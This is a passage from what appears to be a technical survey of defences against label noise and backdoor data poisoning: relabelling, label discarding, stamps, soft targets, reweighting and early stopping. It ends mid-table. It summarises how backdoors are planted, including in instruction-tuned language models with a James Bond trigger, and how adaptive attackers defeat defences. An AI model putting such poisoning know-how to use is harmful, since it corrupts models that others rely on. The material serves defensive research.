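In Kong and colleagues' experiment, a threshold that was too strict did less harm than one that was too loose. Even the strict threshold cut the loss by 94% when 80% of the labels were wrong, and it did no harm when none were. The middle threshold's loss was never more than about 0.011 above the lowest of the three. But they had clean validation data to compute the scores and tune the threshold. A defender without such data should lean towards relabelling too little, especially since a poisoned dataset usually has a small share of bad samples.

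The defender can also estimate the noise rate from the share of samples that Li, Fan and colleagues' detector flags. This share is a lower bound, which is useful because underestimating the noise leads to a stricter threshold. In networks that had already learned their wrong labels, estimates from predictions or from distances between features fell to between 0% and 6%.

Chen and colleagues closely estimated the share of wrong labels by sorting samples into a low-loss and a high-loss group. In four tests on CIFAR-10, the high-loss group held 18%, 44%, 70% and 78% of the images, while the true shares of wrong labels were 18%, 45%, 72% and 81%. But the method always splits the samples into two groups, so it may produce a "noisy" group even when the data is clean.

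### Confirmation bias

A model that relabels its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. Researchers call this confirmation bias. With the snowy horse, it works like this:

1. The model wrongly predicts "deer".
2. The relabelling program replaces "horse" with "deer".
3. The model trains on the new label and gives "deer" a higher probability, both for this picture and for similar ones.
4. In the next round, the picture has a low loss, so the detector no longer flags it. Other snowy horses may now pass the threshold for relabelling as deer.

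Many methods speed this up by sharpening the model's predictions, which means raising each probability to a power and rescaling the results to add up to one. Chen and colleagues use a power of three when noise is heavy, which turns a prediction of 60% deer and 40% horse into a target of 77% and 23%. If the model learns that target exactly, sharpening its prediction again raises "deer" to 97%, even though the model has received no new information about the picture.

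Chen and colleagues observed the problem in DivideMix, an established method that discards suspicious labels and trains on the model's own predictions. They replaced 90% of the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones and compared each image's predicted, given and true labels throughout training. DivideMix learned few of the wrong labels, but for a large share of the images it predicted a class that was neither the given label nor the true one.

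Their own method, Robust Label Refurbishment, keeps some of the given label in the target:

target = w × given label + (1 − w) × predicted label

The weight w is the estimated probability that the given label is right, based on the sample's loss. The method trains two networks, and each one estimates w for the other, so a network's mistakes affect its own training less directly. The table shows the accuracy at the end of training.

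| Method on CIFAR-10 | 20% random labels | 90% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Label Refurbishment | 96.4% | 92.8% |
| With one network | 95.6% | 79.9% |
| Using either the given or the predicted label, not a blend | 96.2% | 23.9% |
| Without strong image distortions in training | 92.5% | 24.3% |
| DivideMix | 95.7% | 75.4% |

At 20% noise, the two networks and the blended labels each added less than a point, but they mattered far more at 90%. The 23.9% figure makes blending look more valuable than it is, because training became unstable and Chen and colleagues found that more tuning could fix this. The distortions, such as random colour changes and masked squares, mattered at least as much as the safeguards against wrong relabelling.

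### Fewer wrong labels without better accuracy

In *Uncertainty Based Detection and Relabeling of Noisy Image Labels*, Köhler, Autenrieth and Beluch (2019) gave random wrong labels to 20,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. In each round, they trained a group of networks and flagged the 5,000 images with the most uncertain predictions. They relabelled these images with the networks' predictions from early in training in one version of the experiment, and with the true labels in the other.

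| Round | Wrong labels, own predictions | Accuracy | Wrong labels, true labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 77.5% | 20,000 | 77.3% |
| 2 | 16,803 | 77.5% | 15,284 | 79.6% |
| 3 | 13,979 | 77.5% | 10,775 | 81.2% |
| 4 | 11,804 | 77.3% | 6,797 | 82.6% |
| 5 | 10,773 | 76.7% | 3,671 | 84.7% |

Relabelling by prediction nearly halved the number of wrong labels, but accuracy fell slightly. Relabelling with true labels raised accuracy by more than seven points. Only part of that gain came from correcting more labels. In its third round, the true-label version had 10,775 wrong labels, almost exactly as many as the prediction version had in its fifth, but its accuracy was 4.5 points higher.

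Köhler and colleagues explain that the networks corrected the labels of easy images, which did little to improve the networks. The images that would have helped most were harder to relabel and stayed wrong. The type of error may also have changed. The original errors were random, so they partly cancelled out, whereas a network's own errors tend to repeat the same confusions between similar classes. A relabelling method can greatly reduce the number of wrong labels in a dataset without making it more useful for training.

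Automatic correction can do better than this. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) compared methods on data where 20% of the labels were wrong and the errors depended on the image. For one class, the DISC method relabelled samples so well that it trained on nearly all of them with correct labels, and it had the highest accuracy on that class. Co-teaching, which selects samples without relabelling them, kept almost all the class's correctly labelled images but also many mislabelled ones, and did about as well as ordinary training.

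### Making wrong corrections reversible

Kye, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation*, argue that earlier correction methods relied too heavily on their own changes. They call wrong relabelling "miscorrection". Their method, FasTEN, stores the original labels and decides again on every pass through the data whether to relabel each sample. If the current prediction is no longer confident enough, the sample gets its original label back.

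FasTEN also uses a small verified set, 1,000 images for CIFAR-10, to estimate how often images of each true class currently carry each label. Suppose it estimates that 30% of horses are now labelled "deer". If the model gives a picture a 99% probability of being a horse and a 1% probability of being a deer, the label "deer" would normally produce a loss of 4.6. FasTEN instead calculates the loss from the probability that a picture with that prediction would be labelled "deer", which is about 31%. This reduces the loss to 1.2, so the wrong label has less influence on the model.

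Kye and colleagues tested the effect of wrong corrections on CIFAR-10 with 80% label noise by randomly altering some of the corrected labels. The accuracy of MLaC, a competing method, fell steeply as they altered more labels. MSLC, another competing method, eventually did worse than it would have without any correction. FasTEN's label correction did not lower its accuracy even when all the corrections were random.

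Correcting labels improved FasTEN's accuracy modestly, from 77.1% to 77.8% on Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs with many wrong labels. FasTEN's estimates apply to whole classes, so it cannot treat a snowy horse differently from an ordinary one or detect that wrong labels go with a trigger. Random alterations are also probably easier to withstand than the repeated mistakes of confirmation bias.

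*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) develops the same idea. It alternates between training two networks together to estimate how classes get mislabelled and using that estimate to replace the labels with soft labels.

### Evaluations that leave out over-correction

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) assumes that a specialist correctly relabels every flagged sample. It flags as many samples as there are wrong labels and measures the share of wrong labels left unflagged. Assuming perfect relabelling is sensible for comparing detectors, which is the benchmark's purpose, but it means that false alarms take up only the specialist's time and that flagging more samples can never make the data worse.

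An automatic relabeller can give clean samples wrong labels. Suppose 500 of 50,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 5,000 samples to catch 490 of them. If every flagged sample then gets its correct label, as the benchmark assumes, ten wrong labels remain. If the relabeller is right 85% of the time, about 760 remain, more than at the start. The benchmark's assumption could also hide differences between detectors. Two detectors may miss the same number of wrong labels, but an automatic relabeller will mislabel more clean samples if a detector's false alarms are mostly on ambiguous ones.

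Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, do include these errors in their formulas. They ask language models whether readings from phones and watches match the labelled activity, such as walking or sitting, and, if not, what the right label would be. Their count of the remaining poisoned data has the same three parts as the one at the start of this section, and they count a clean sample with an altered label as newly poisoned.

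They divide this count by the original number of poisoned samples and call the result the probability that a sample remains poisoned. This ratio can exceed one because wrongly relabelled clean samples increase the count but not the divisor. In the earlier example, with a relabeller that is right 80% of the time, it would be 1.3.

Given one example of each activity, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini detected every poisoned sample and named the right activity each time. But the tests included no clean samples, so they measured neither false alarms nor over-correction. A program that called every sample poisoned would have had the same detection score.

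The tests without examples show which activities are easy to confuse. Mithsara and colleagues swapped labels between similar activities in 14 tests on one dataset. ChatGPT-3.5 flagged 11 of the swaps but named the right activity and no other in only two of them. It twice labelled jogging as walking downstairs. ChatGPT-4 flagged all 14 and corrected 13. A model that confuses similar activities would probably also mislabel some clean samples.

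### Ways to limit wrong relabelling

One remedy is to require stronger evidence to relabel a sample than to flag it. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with 90% random labels. A third of the way through training, they relabelled every image for which the average prediction of two networks reached a set confidence. Without relabelling, accuracy was 89.8%.

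| Confidence required | Images given a predicted label | Wrong among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 7,700 | 84.9% |
| 50% | 42,641 | 3,625 | 90.5% |
| 70% | 29,715 | 773 | 92.8% |
| 80% | 13,405 | 121 | 92.9% |
| 95% | 483 | 0 | 91.3% |

Relabelling every image gave lower accuracy than relabelling none. The predicted labels were 84.6% correct, and the final model was 84.9% accurate, so it seems to have learned little beyond its own earlier predictions. Relabelling at the 95% threshold made no mistakes but corrected too few images to help much. Thresholds from 70% to 80% worked about equally well. With less noise, the best threshold would probably be higher, because there would be fewer wrong labels to correct and more correct labels that could be changed by mistake.

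Limiting each sample to one relabelling prevents mistakes from building up over several rounds. Wang, Peng and colleagues reached 92.9% by relabelling once and 92.7% by relabelling twice, so the second round did not help, but the difference is too small to show that it did harm. Later rounds also helped less in Köhler and colleagues' experiments, where the first round of relabelling by prediction removed 3,197 wrong labels and the fourth removed only 1,031, although each round relabelled 5,000 images. Defenders who want to keep relabelling can instead restore original labels, as FasTEN does.

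Requiring several models to agree filters out mistakes that only one of them makes. But models trained on the same data often share mistakes, as Brodley and Friedl's classifiers did, so a model trained on other data is a better check.

Requiring detectors to agree also limits how much relabelling can achieve. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, flipping the labels of the apps that all three detectors flagged did not improve the model. According to the study, changing fewer than 1% of the labels could hardly affect a measure taken over 261,155 test apps.

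Human review is the most direct safeguard, and a defender can reserve it for the hard cases. *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* (2026) does this for microscope images that pathologists use in diagnosis. A model trained on fully verified images automatically corrects simple errors, such as missing labels. Pathologists correct the complex ones, using two models' predictions as suggestions.

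Such suggestions can mislead reviewers, because people tend to confirm whatever class a program proposes (*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, 2026). A reviewer who sees "deer?" next to the snowy horse may approve the model's mistake. To reduce this bias, the study also had reviewers choose the class themselves, without a suggestion, for a mixed set of objects. This took much longer, but comparing the two sets of answers shows how strong the bias is. A defender could therefore use the slower task on a small part of the data to check the rest.

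## Discarding only the label, softening it, or combining removal with relabelling

If a defender requires stronger evidence to relabel a sample than to flag it, some flagged samples will not qualify for relabelling. The defender can delete those samples, keep them without their labels, or keep them but reduce their influence on training.

### Removing some flagged images and relabelling others

Wang and colleagues tested removal and relabelling, separately and together, on the same 1,000 patched images in CIFAR-10.

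| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.19% | 98.4% |
| Removal only | 91.94% | 68.9% |
| Relabelling only | 94.06% | 79.8% |
| Both | 92.37% | 4.2% |

The combined method takes a vote among each image's 2,500 nearest neighbours (half the size of a class) and flags the image if the winning class differs from the given label. It relabels a flagged image only if the neighbours agree more strongly than they do for 80% of the accepted images, and deletes it otherwise.

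Removal alone failed because the filter missed 32 poisoned images, and no correctly labelled patched images remained to counteract them. Relabelling alone failed because many poisoned images did not pass the second threshold and kept the attacker's label. Suppose that 300 of the 968 flagged poisoned images passed it. Relabelling alone would then leave 700 patched images with the attacker's label and 300 with the right one. Relabelling those 300 and removing the other 668 would leave only 32 with the attacker's label, so most of the remaining patched images would be correctly labelled.

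Most of the lost accuracy came from deletion, which cost 2.25 points on its own, while relabelling cost 0.13.

This comparison covers one attack on one dataset, and removal alone can work if the detector is better. When given the target class, activation clustering and spectral signatures both cut the same attack's success rate to 3.2% by deletion and kept accuracy at 94.5%. But when the trigger was a faint checkerboard over the whole image, they left the success rate at 97% or more. The combined method reduced it to 2.6%. Across four attacks, the combined method left success rates of 2.6% to 4.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 to 2.7 points.

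On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the combined method lowered accuracy from 94.45% to 91.71%. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest first checking whether a dataset is poisoned, and filtering only if it is.

The method is weaker against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker can design a patch that moves poisoned images towards the target class in feature space, so that their neighbours' labels match the false label. After the defence, the attack success rate was 9.1% with a patch 3 pixels wide and 33.4% with one 11 pixels wide.

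### Keeping the image without its label

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on labelled and unlabelled samples together. The total loss is

loss on labelled samples + λ × loss on unlabelled samples

where λ sets how much the unlabelled samples count. A common method, MixMatch, has the model predict the class of several distorted versions of an unlabelled picture. It averages the predictions, sharpens the average and uses the result as the target. The attacker's label therefore plays no direct part in training, but the model can still learn from the picture.

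Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, built a defence on this idea, known as DBD. It has three stages:

1. Train the network to produce features without using any labels, as Wang and colleagues do.
2. Freeze those features and train only the final layer, using all the given labels. Treat the half of the images with the lowest loss as credible.
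3. Discard the labels of the other half and train the whole network with MixMatch.

The first stage is essential. When Huang and colleagues trained the features with labels instead, a patch attack still succeeded 100% of the time.

DBD discards half the labels, no matter how few are bad. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, at least 22,500 of the 25,000 discarded labels belong to clean images. Even so, clean accuracy fell by only 2.0 to 3.1 points in tests of three dirty-label attacks, and attack success fell below 2%. On a subset of ImageNet, accuracy changed by about a point or less. Deleting half the dataset would probably have lowered accuracy more, because the model would have lost the images as well as the labels.

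Wang and colleagues found that DBD performed about as well as their own method against 1,000 poisoned images. As they added more checkerboard images, however, the attack success rate against DBD rose to nearly 100% and DBD's clean accuracy fell. They suggest this happens because DBD keeps re-sorting images into its credible group during the final stage. If a few poisoned images enter that group, the model learns the backdoor from them. This lowers the loss on other poisoned images, so the next round of sorting readmits some of them. Wang and colleagues' method sorts the images only once, and it still worked with 10% of the data poisoned.

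Another weakness is that DBD's second stage trains the final layer on every given label, including the attacker's, which can plant the backdoor before DBD sorts any samples (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023, *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*).

The ASD defence starts with ten verified images per class and treats all the others as unlabelled. It gradually restores the labels of images with a low loss, first within each class and then across the whole dataset. These two steps leave out hard clean images, such as a horse in snow, because their losses are as high as those of poisoned images.

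To recover hard clean images, ASD trains a temporary copy of the model for one pass over the whole dataset, using the given labels. The loss falls quickly on poisoned images and slowly on hard clean ones, so ASD restores the labels of the images whose loss fell least. Without this step, accuracy reached only about 80% in tests with 20% of the data poisoned.

Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, ASD lowered average clean accuracy from 94.2% to 93.3% and average attack success to 1.1%. In the same tests, DBD averaged 91.5% clean accuracy and 17.0% attack success. Its average attack success was higher because it failed completely against one attack that varies the trigger from image to image.

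ASD depends on its verified images being clean. It withstood up to three poisoned images among the 100, but when four were poisoned, two of the four attacks tested succeeded about 99% of the time. When Gao and colleagues replaced the verified CIFAR-10 images with 100 clean ImageNet pictures, attack success stayed below 4% and accuracy was about 92% to 93%.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* tests more directly whether to keep suspicious images without their labels. Its method, HARVEY, normally deletes the images it flags. A variation keeps them without labels and trains with MixMatch. Averaged over four attacks, clean accuracy was 93.3% with deletion and 92.9% with the unlabelled images. Attack success was 0.8% with deletion and 0.2% when the images were kept. Training on the unlabelled images took six times as long.

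Keeping the flagged images without their labels did not improve accuracy here, probably because HARVEY had flagged few clean ones. Its reported precision and recall imply that it flagged between about 2,200 and 4,000 of the 45,000 clean images in each test, whereas DBD discards the labels of more than 20,000. Unlabelled training is therefore most useful when the detector flags many clean images by mistake.

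### Relabelling with a stamp

In *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023) protect a model by planting a second, harmless backdoor. They flag a small part of the data, usually 5%, and predict a new label for each flagged image. If the new label differs from the old one, they relabel the image and add a "stamp", a black 2 × 2 pixel square, in its corner. They leave all other images unchanged.

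The model still learns to associate the attacker's trigger with "car", but it also learns to give a picture with both the trigger and the stamp its predicted true label. When the model is in use, the defender stamps every input, so a picture of a horse with the trigger has both marks. Clean inputs have only the stamp, which has little effect without the trigger.

Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced attack success to 0.5% and lowered average clean accuracy from 94.0% to 92.4%. With a larger network, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.0%. The largest loss, about three points, occurred where the detector had flagged many clean images. Wrongly relabelled images can affect clean inputs because both carry the stamp.

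Liu and colleagues varied the share of images they flagged. The table shows clean accuracy followed by attack success for a patch attack on CIFAR-10.

| Share of data flagged | 1% of data poisoned | 10% of data poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6%, 100% | 94.0%, 100% |
| 1% | 94.5%, 1.0% | 94.2%, 62.0% |
| 5% | 94.5%, 0.8% | 93.3%, 1.2% |
| 10% | 91.2%, 0.8% | 93.0%, 0.1% |

Flagging half as many images as the attacker had poisoned was enough to stop the attack, so the defender doesn't have to find every poisoned image. When only a tenth as many were flagged, the attack still worked more than half the time. Flagging ten times as many lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

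The original backdoor stays in the model, so the defence works only if every input carries the stamp. Anyone who obtains the model and runs it without the stamp can still trigger the attack.

Even with the stamp, the model classified only 73% of triggered inputs correctly on average, because many of the predicted labels it had trained on were wrong. As an optional check, the defender can run each input with and without the stamp and reject it if the predictions differ. With this check, the model rejected or correctly classified 99.4% of triggered inputs. It also rejected 3.4% of clean inputs, most of which it would have misclassified anyway.

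### How softened labels and reduced weights change the loss

With the weight w and target q from the general loss formula, each training step moves the model's score for class c in proportion to

w × (q(c) − p(c))

where p(c) is the probability the model currently gives to that class. Suppose the model gives the correctly labelled snowy horse a 60% probability of being a horse and 40% of being a deer, and the detector flags it by mistake.

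| Action | Push on the "horse" score |
|---|---|
| Keep the label | +0.40 |
| Keep the label with a weight of 0.2 | +0.08 |
| Remove the image | 0 |
| Soften to half horse, half deer | −0.10 |
| Relabel as deer | −0.60 |

Softening does one sixth as much immediate damage as relabelling here. When the target moves a share s of the probability to the new class, the push is 0.4 − s.

The difference grows as training continues. Training on a hard label keeps raising the probability of "deer" until it is nearly 100%, whereas training on a softened label stops changing the model's probabilities once they match the target. Softening also limits the loss from a confident, correct prediction. If the model gives "horse" 99% and "deer" 1%, relabelling the picture as a deer produces a loss of 4.6, while a target of 90% horse and 10% deer produces 0.47.

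But softening weakens the repair of poisoned images in the same way. A natural choice for s is the probability that the given label is wrong. Wang and colleagues' filter has a precision of 15%, so a defender who set s to 0.15 for every flagged image would leave 85% of the target on the original label. The patched horses would still be labelled 85% "car". The model could then learn to predict "car" with 85% probability for any image with the patch, and the attack would still succeed. Softening stops a backdoor only if s is much higher for poisoned images than for unusual clean ones.

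Reducing weights has the same limitation. If the defender gives all 968 flagged poisoned images a weight of 0.2, together they count as much as about 194 images at full weight, and as few as 50 patched images at full weight can plant a backdoor. The weights on poisoned images therefore have to be close to zero, or even negative, while those on clean images stay high.

### Soft targets from an outside model

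A model trained on other data can supply a different target for each image. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a public model trained to match images with texts. CLIP can sort pictures into named classes without further training.

Their defence first trains an ordinary model on the suspect data. It then ranks every image by the loss that CLIP gives its label, and again by the loss that the suspect model gives it after five passes through the data. A high loss from CLIP suggests a wrong label. An unusually low loss from the suspect model suggests a trigger, even if the label is right. The defence flags images at the suspicious end of either ranking and keeps about 70% of the data as clean. (The paper gives its two cut-offs in opposite orders in different places.)

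The defence then trains the suspect model further with three losses. The first trains it to predict the clean group's labels, and the second penalises it for predicting the flagged group's given labels. The third brings its predictions on flagged images closer to CLIP's full set of probabilities, which serve as softened labels.

| Losses used | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success rate |
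|---|---|---|
| Clean group only | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| Clean group, pushing away from flagged labels | 93.0% | 53.5% |
| Clean group, CLIP's soft targets | 92.9% | 13.5% |
| All three | 93.1% | 0.1% |

Training on the soft targets reduced attack success far more than training the model away from the given labels, and neither reduced clean accuracy. The model had already learned the backdoor before this extra training, so the first row does not test ordinary removal.

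In the main tests of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, the full defence raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.2% and cut attack success from 97.2% to 0.2%. Some of the accuracy gain may have come from starting with poorly trained models. Xu, Yang and colleagues used BackdoorBench's code where they could, and Xu, Xu and Zhu found that the benchmark had a faulty training schedule for some attacks. One of these was WaNet, against which the defence raised accuracy by 3.4 points.

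Discarding labels does little against attacks that leave the labels unchanged, because the model's own guess will usually restore the label the attacker wanted. Xu, Yang and colleagues found that three such attacks had success rates of 58% to 98% against DBD, and that two of the three had success rates of 89% or more against ASD. Their own defence reduced all three to 0.1% or less.

The method needs an outside model with some ability at the task. On photographs of house numbers, CLIP classified only 13.4% of the digits correctly, little better than guessing, and one of three attacks still succeeded 100% of the time after the defence. Across 17 datasets, clean accuracy fell by at most 4.2 points and sometimes rose. A backdoor planted in CLIP did not pass to the defended model in three tests.

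### Weights that can fall below zero

*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) combines temporary removal with varying weights. Its method, PGRL, starts with ten verified images per class and averages each class's features into a prototype. During training, it assigns each image to a class, mainly by finding the closest prototype, and trains on the image only if that class matches its label. An image left out at one step can return later as the features improve, so mistaken exclusions can be reversed.

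PGRL also gives each image a weight between −1 and 1, based on how close its features are to those of verified images with the same label. The closest 90% of images get a weight of 1, and the weights of the rest fall towards −1 as their distance grows. A negative weight trains the model to unlearn the label. Unlearning would be harmful if the label were correct, so PGRL stops it once the model no longer predicts that label.

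The prototype check and the weights each work where the other fails, as removal and relabelling did in Wang and colleagues' test. In a simple patch attack with 5% of the data poisoned, the prototype check caught 1% of the poison and the weights caught 98%. The prototype check did better than the weights against an attack that includes cover samples, which are images with the trigger and their correct labels. Cover samples make the backdoor harder to learn and the poisoned images harder to separate. With 0.3% of the data poisoned in that attack, the prototype check caught 95% of the poison and the weights caught only 7%.

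The two parts together kept clean accuracy above 91% and attack success below 2% in tests of three attacks on CIFAR-10, each at both poisoning rates. On ImageNet, the defence lowered accuracy from 67% to 66% and attack success from 97% to 1%.

Most of the flags were wrong at the lower rate. In the patch attack, PGRL flagged all 150 or so poisoned images but also 3% of the clean ones (about 1,500), a precision of around 9%. Its clean accuracy shows that a model can tolerate many mistaken flags if they affect only a small share of the data. Guo and colleagues also designed an attack that defeats PGRL, but it requires full knowledge of the defence.

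### Comparing the newest defences

HARVEY, a 2025 method, uses deletion alone and loses less accuracy than most of the mixed approaches. It finds poisoned images using a model trained to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible. This model also flags most clean images in the attacker's target class, so HARVEY uses an earlier version of the model to recover them before deleting the other flagged images.

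The table gives each defence's results on CIFAR-10 as its developers reported them. The attacks and poisoning rates differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Defence | Treatment of flagged images | Clean accuracy before and after | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Relabel the clearest, delete the rest | 93.9%, 92.1% | 3.7% |
| DBD, 2022 | Discard the label | 94.5%, 91.8% | 0.9% |
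| ASD, 2023 | Discard the label | 94.2%, 93.3% | 1.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Stamp and relabel | 94.0%, 92.4% | 0.5% |
| Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025 | Unlearn the label, add soft targets | 91.7%, 93.2% | 0.2% |
| PGRL, 2025 | Leave out or reweight | after: over 91% | under 2% |
| HARVEY, 2025 | Delete | 93.7%, 93.6% | 0.9% |

Other researchers often get worse results with DBD. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports an average attack success rate of 73% for DBD with 10% of the data poisoned, although Huang and colleagues found that it still worked at 20%. But *Training with More Confidence* (2022) reran DBD against six attacks and found success rates below 2% for all six. Seven sets of tests on CIFAR-10 include a version of the blend attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the image.

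| Who tested DBD against a blend attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 92.2% | 1.7% |
| *Training with More Confidence* | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 91.9% | 1.4% |
| Gao and colleagues | 91.7% | 0.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | 92.6% | 1.9% |
| Xu, Yang and colleagues | 93.0% | 100% |
| *Two Sides of the Same Coin* | 90.3% | 99.9% |

The poisoning rate alone can't explain why DBD worked in some tests and failed in others, because it did both at 5% and at 10%. Liu and colleagues offer a possible reason. They found that DBD did worse when the trigger could also be added to images already in the target class, which DBD's original tests never allowed. Those images have correct labels, so DBD is likely to trust them, and the model can learn the trigger from them. Clean accuracy didn't reveal the failures, since the attack always worked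 on the model with the highest clean accuracy in the table.

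## Early stopping and the order in which a model learns its data

DBD, ASD and HARVEY all sort images by their loss partway through training. This works only if the network learns good and bad samples at different speeds. Networks usually fit randomly mislabelled samples last, so stopping early leaves many wrong labels unlearned. But they often fit backdoored samples first, in which case stopping early keeps the backdoor and loses accuracy on hard clean samples.

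### Random errors come late

In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) gave random labels to some of 50,000 images of handwritten digits. After 200 epochs, or passes through the data, their network had fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, and did badly on new digits. When they stopped training early, the network predicted the true digit for nearly all the training images, even when half of them had random labels.

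They also proved a version of this result for a simple case. The theorem assumes that:

- the inputs fall into tight, distinct clusters of similar size, and each cluster belongs to one class;
- each class has a number between −1 and 1 as its label, and any two of these numbers differ by at least δ;
- at most a share δ/8 of the labels in each cluster is wrong;
- the network has one hidden layer, which is wide enough, and trains by gradient descent on the squared error.

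With high probability, the network then reaches a point where it gives the right class for every input near a cluster centre, including every mislabelled training sample. The number of steps this takes depends on the clusters, not on the number of samples. The theorem allows 25% wrong labels with two classes labelled −1 and 1, but only 2.8% with ten evenly spaced classes, which is far less than the network tolerated in the experiment.

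The proof splits the network's error into two parts. If f is the prediction, y the given label and ỹ the true one, then

y − f = (ỹ − f) + (y − ỹ)

The first part is what the network still has to learn about the true labels. It is similar for all the samples in a cluster, so their updates add up. The second part is the label error, which conflicts with the labels of neighbouring samples, so its update mostly cancels out. In a simplified linear model, each training step multiplies the error on a given pattern by 1 − s, where s is large for patterns that many samples share. If s is 0.5 for the shared pattern and 0.001 for a single wrong label, ten steps remove 99.9% of the first error and 1% of the second.

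### Backdoors often come first

The theorem assumes a limit on the share of wrong labels in each cluster. Patched pictures can break that condition because the patch makes them resemble one another and the attacker has labelled them all "car", so that is the majority label in their group.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. Each time, the average loss fell faster on the backdoored images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on backdoored images was almost zero after two epochs of a 100-epoch run. Stopping early enough to avoid those backdoors would leave a model that had learned little from the clean images. A model stopped slightly later would have the backdoor but would still misclassify many unusual clean images, such as horses in snow.

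Networks don't always learn a backdoor before the ordinary task. Li, Koren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which networks were more accurate on clean samples than on poisoned ones early in training, but note that it tested only simple patch attacks. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, which studies models that many participants train together, suggests that the order depends on the amount of poison. On handwritten characters, the network learned the backdoor more slowly than the ordinary task when few participants were malicious, and faster when many were. Li, Koren and colleagues likewise found that the loss on patched images fell faster as the poisoned share rose from 1% to 10%. Early stopping is therefore more promising when little of the data is poisoned, although the difficulty of the ordinary task also affects which is learned first.

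### Fewer epochs for language models

Two studies of poisoned text found that the model learned the attack slowly. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) poisoned a model that rates film reviews so that it labelled negative sentences positive if they mentioned a certain James Bond film. Accuracy on ordinary reviews rose quickly and then levelled off, while the attack success rate climbed gradually. Stopping training earlier than usual therefore weakened the attack but lost some accuracy.

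*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) measured that loss of accuracy on a three-billion-parameter model trained to follow written instructions. The training set had about 5,000 examples, including 100 poisoned ones that paired negative texts mentioning James Bond with the label "positive". The table shows the attack success rate on tasks the model had not trained on.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Loss of validation accuracy |
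|---|---|---|
| None (ten epochs) | 92.8% | – |
| Stop after two epochs | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate | 29.9% | 8.0% |
| Delete the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss, then retrain | 35.2% | 3.0% |

Early stopping weakened the attack most, and deletion reduced accuracy the least. Most of the rise in attack success came between the third and sixth epochs. Larger models reached the same attack success rate in fewer epochs, so a safe stopping time for one model may be too late for a larger one.

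### The epoch as a detection threshold

The deletion in the last row of the table also depends on timing, because the defender has to choose the epoch at which to measure the loss. For three points in training, the same study worked out how much data a defender would have to delete to catch half the poison. The precision figures are based on the approximate size of the training set.

| Loss measured after | Data deleted to catch half the poison | Approximate precision |
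|---|---|---|
| No training on these data | 22.4% | 4% |
| Two epochs | 6.3% | 16% |
| Six epochs | 53.2% | 2% |

Before training, the loss was high on many clean examples as well as the poisoned ones. By the sixth epoch, the model had learned the poisoned examples, so their loss no longer stood out. The ranking was then no better than deleting examples at random, which would also catch about half the poison by removing half the data. With the same detector and the same recall target, a change of four epochs therefore increased the amount of clean data discarded about tenfold.

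This filter removes high-loss examples, while a filter for backdoors that the model learns quickly removes low-loss ones. A defender who is wrong about whether the model learns clean or poisoned samples first will delete clean samples and keep poisoned ones.

Timing matters for low-loss filters as well. Li, Koren and colleagues trained on data in which 10% of the images were patched, and after 20 epochs they selected the 1% of images with the lowest loss. Poisoned images made up only 26% of that selection on CIFAR-10 and 21% on a subset of ImageNet, but 89% on a set of traffic signs. By then, the networks had learned many clean images as well as the patched ones.

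### Anti-backdoor learning

The method that Li, Koren and colleagues propose, ABL, keeps the two groups apart for longer:

1. Train for 20 epochs with a trap at a loss of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the given label. If a sample's loss falls below 0.5, the training step reverses and pushes it back up. Clean samples tend to hover near the trap, while backdoored ones fall so fast that they escape it.
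2. Set aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
3. Train on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to build up accuracy.
4. Train for 20 more epochs to unlearn the labels of the samples set aside.

With the trap, every image set aside in the patch test was poisoned, on all three datasets. The timing also mattered less. Across four attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success stayed between 10% and 12%, and average clean accuracy between 83.6% and 85.7%, as the end of the first stage moved from epoch 10 to epoch 40. Epoch 20 was best on both measures.

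Unlearning lets ABL work with a small, precise set of flagged samples. When half the dataset was poisoned, flagging 1% of the data reduced attack success to between 5% and 27%. Flagging more samples lowered attack success further but reduced clean accuracy, because the model then unlearned clean images too.

Li, Koren and colleagues also compared other ways of treating the flagged images. For this test they flagged 20% of CIFAR-10 when 10% was poisoned, so at least half the flagged images were clean.

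| Treatment of the flagged 20% | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
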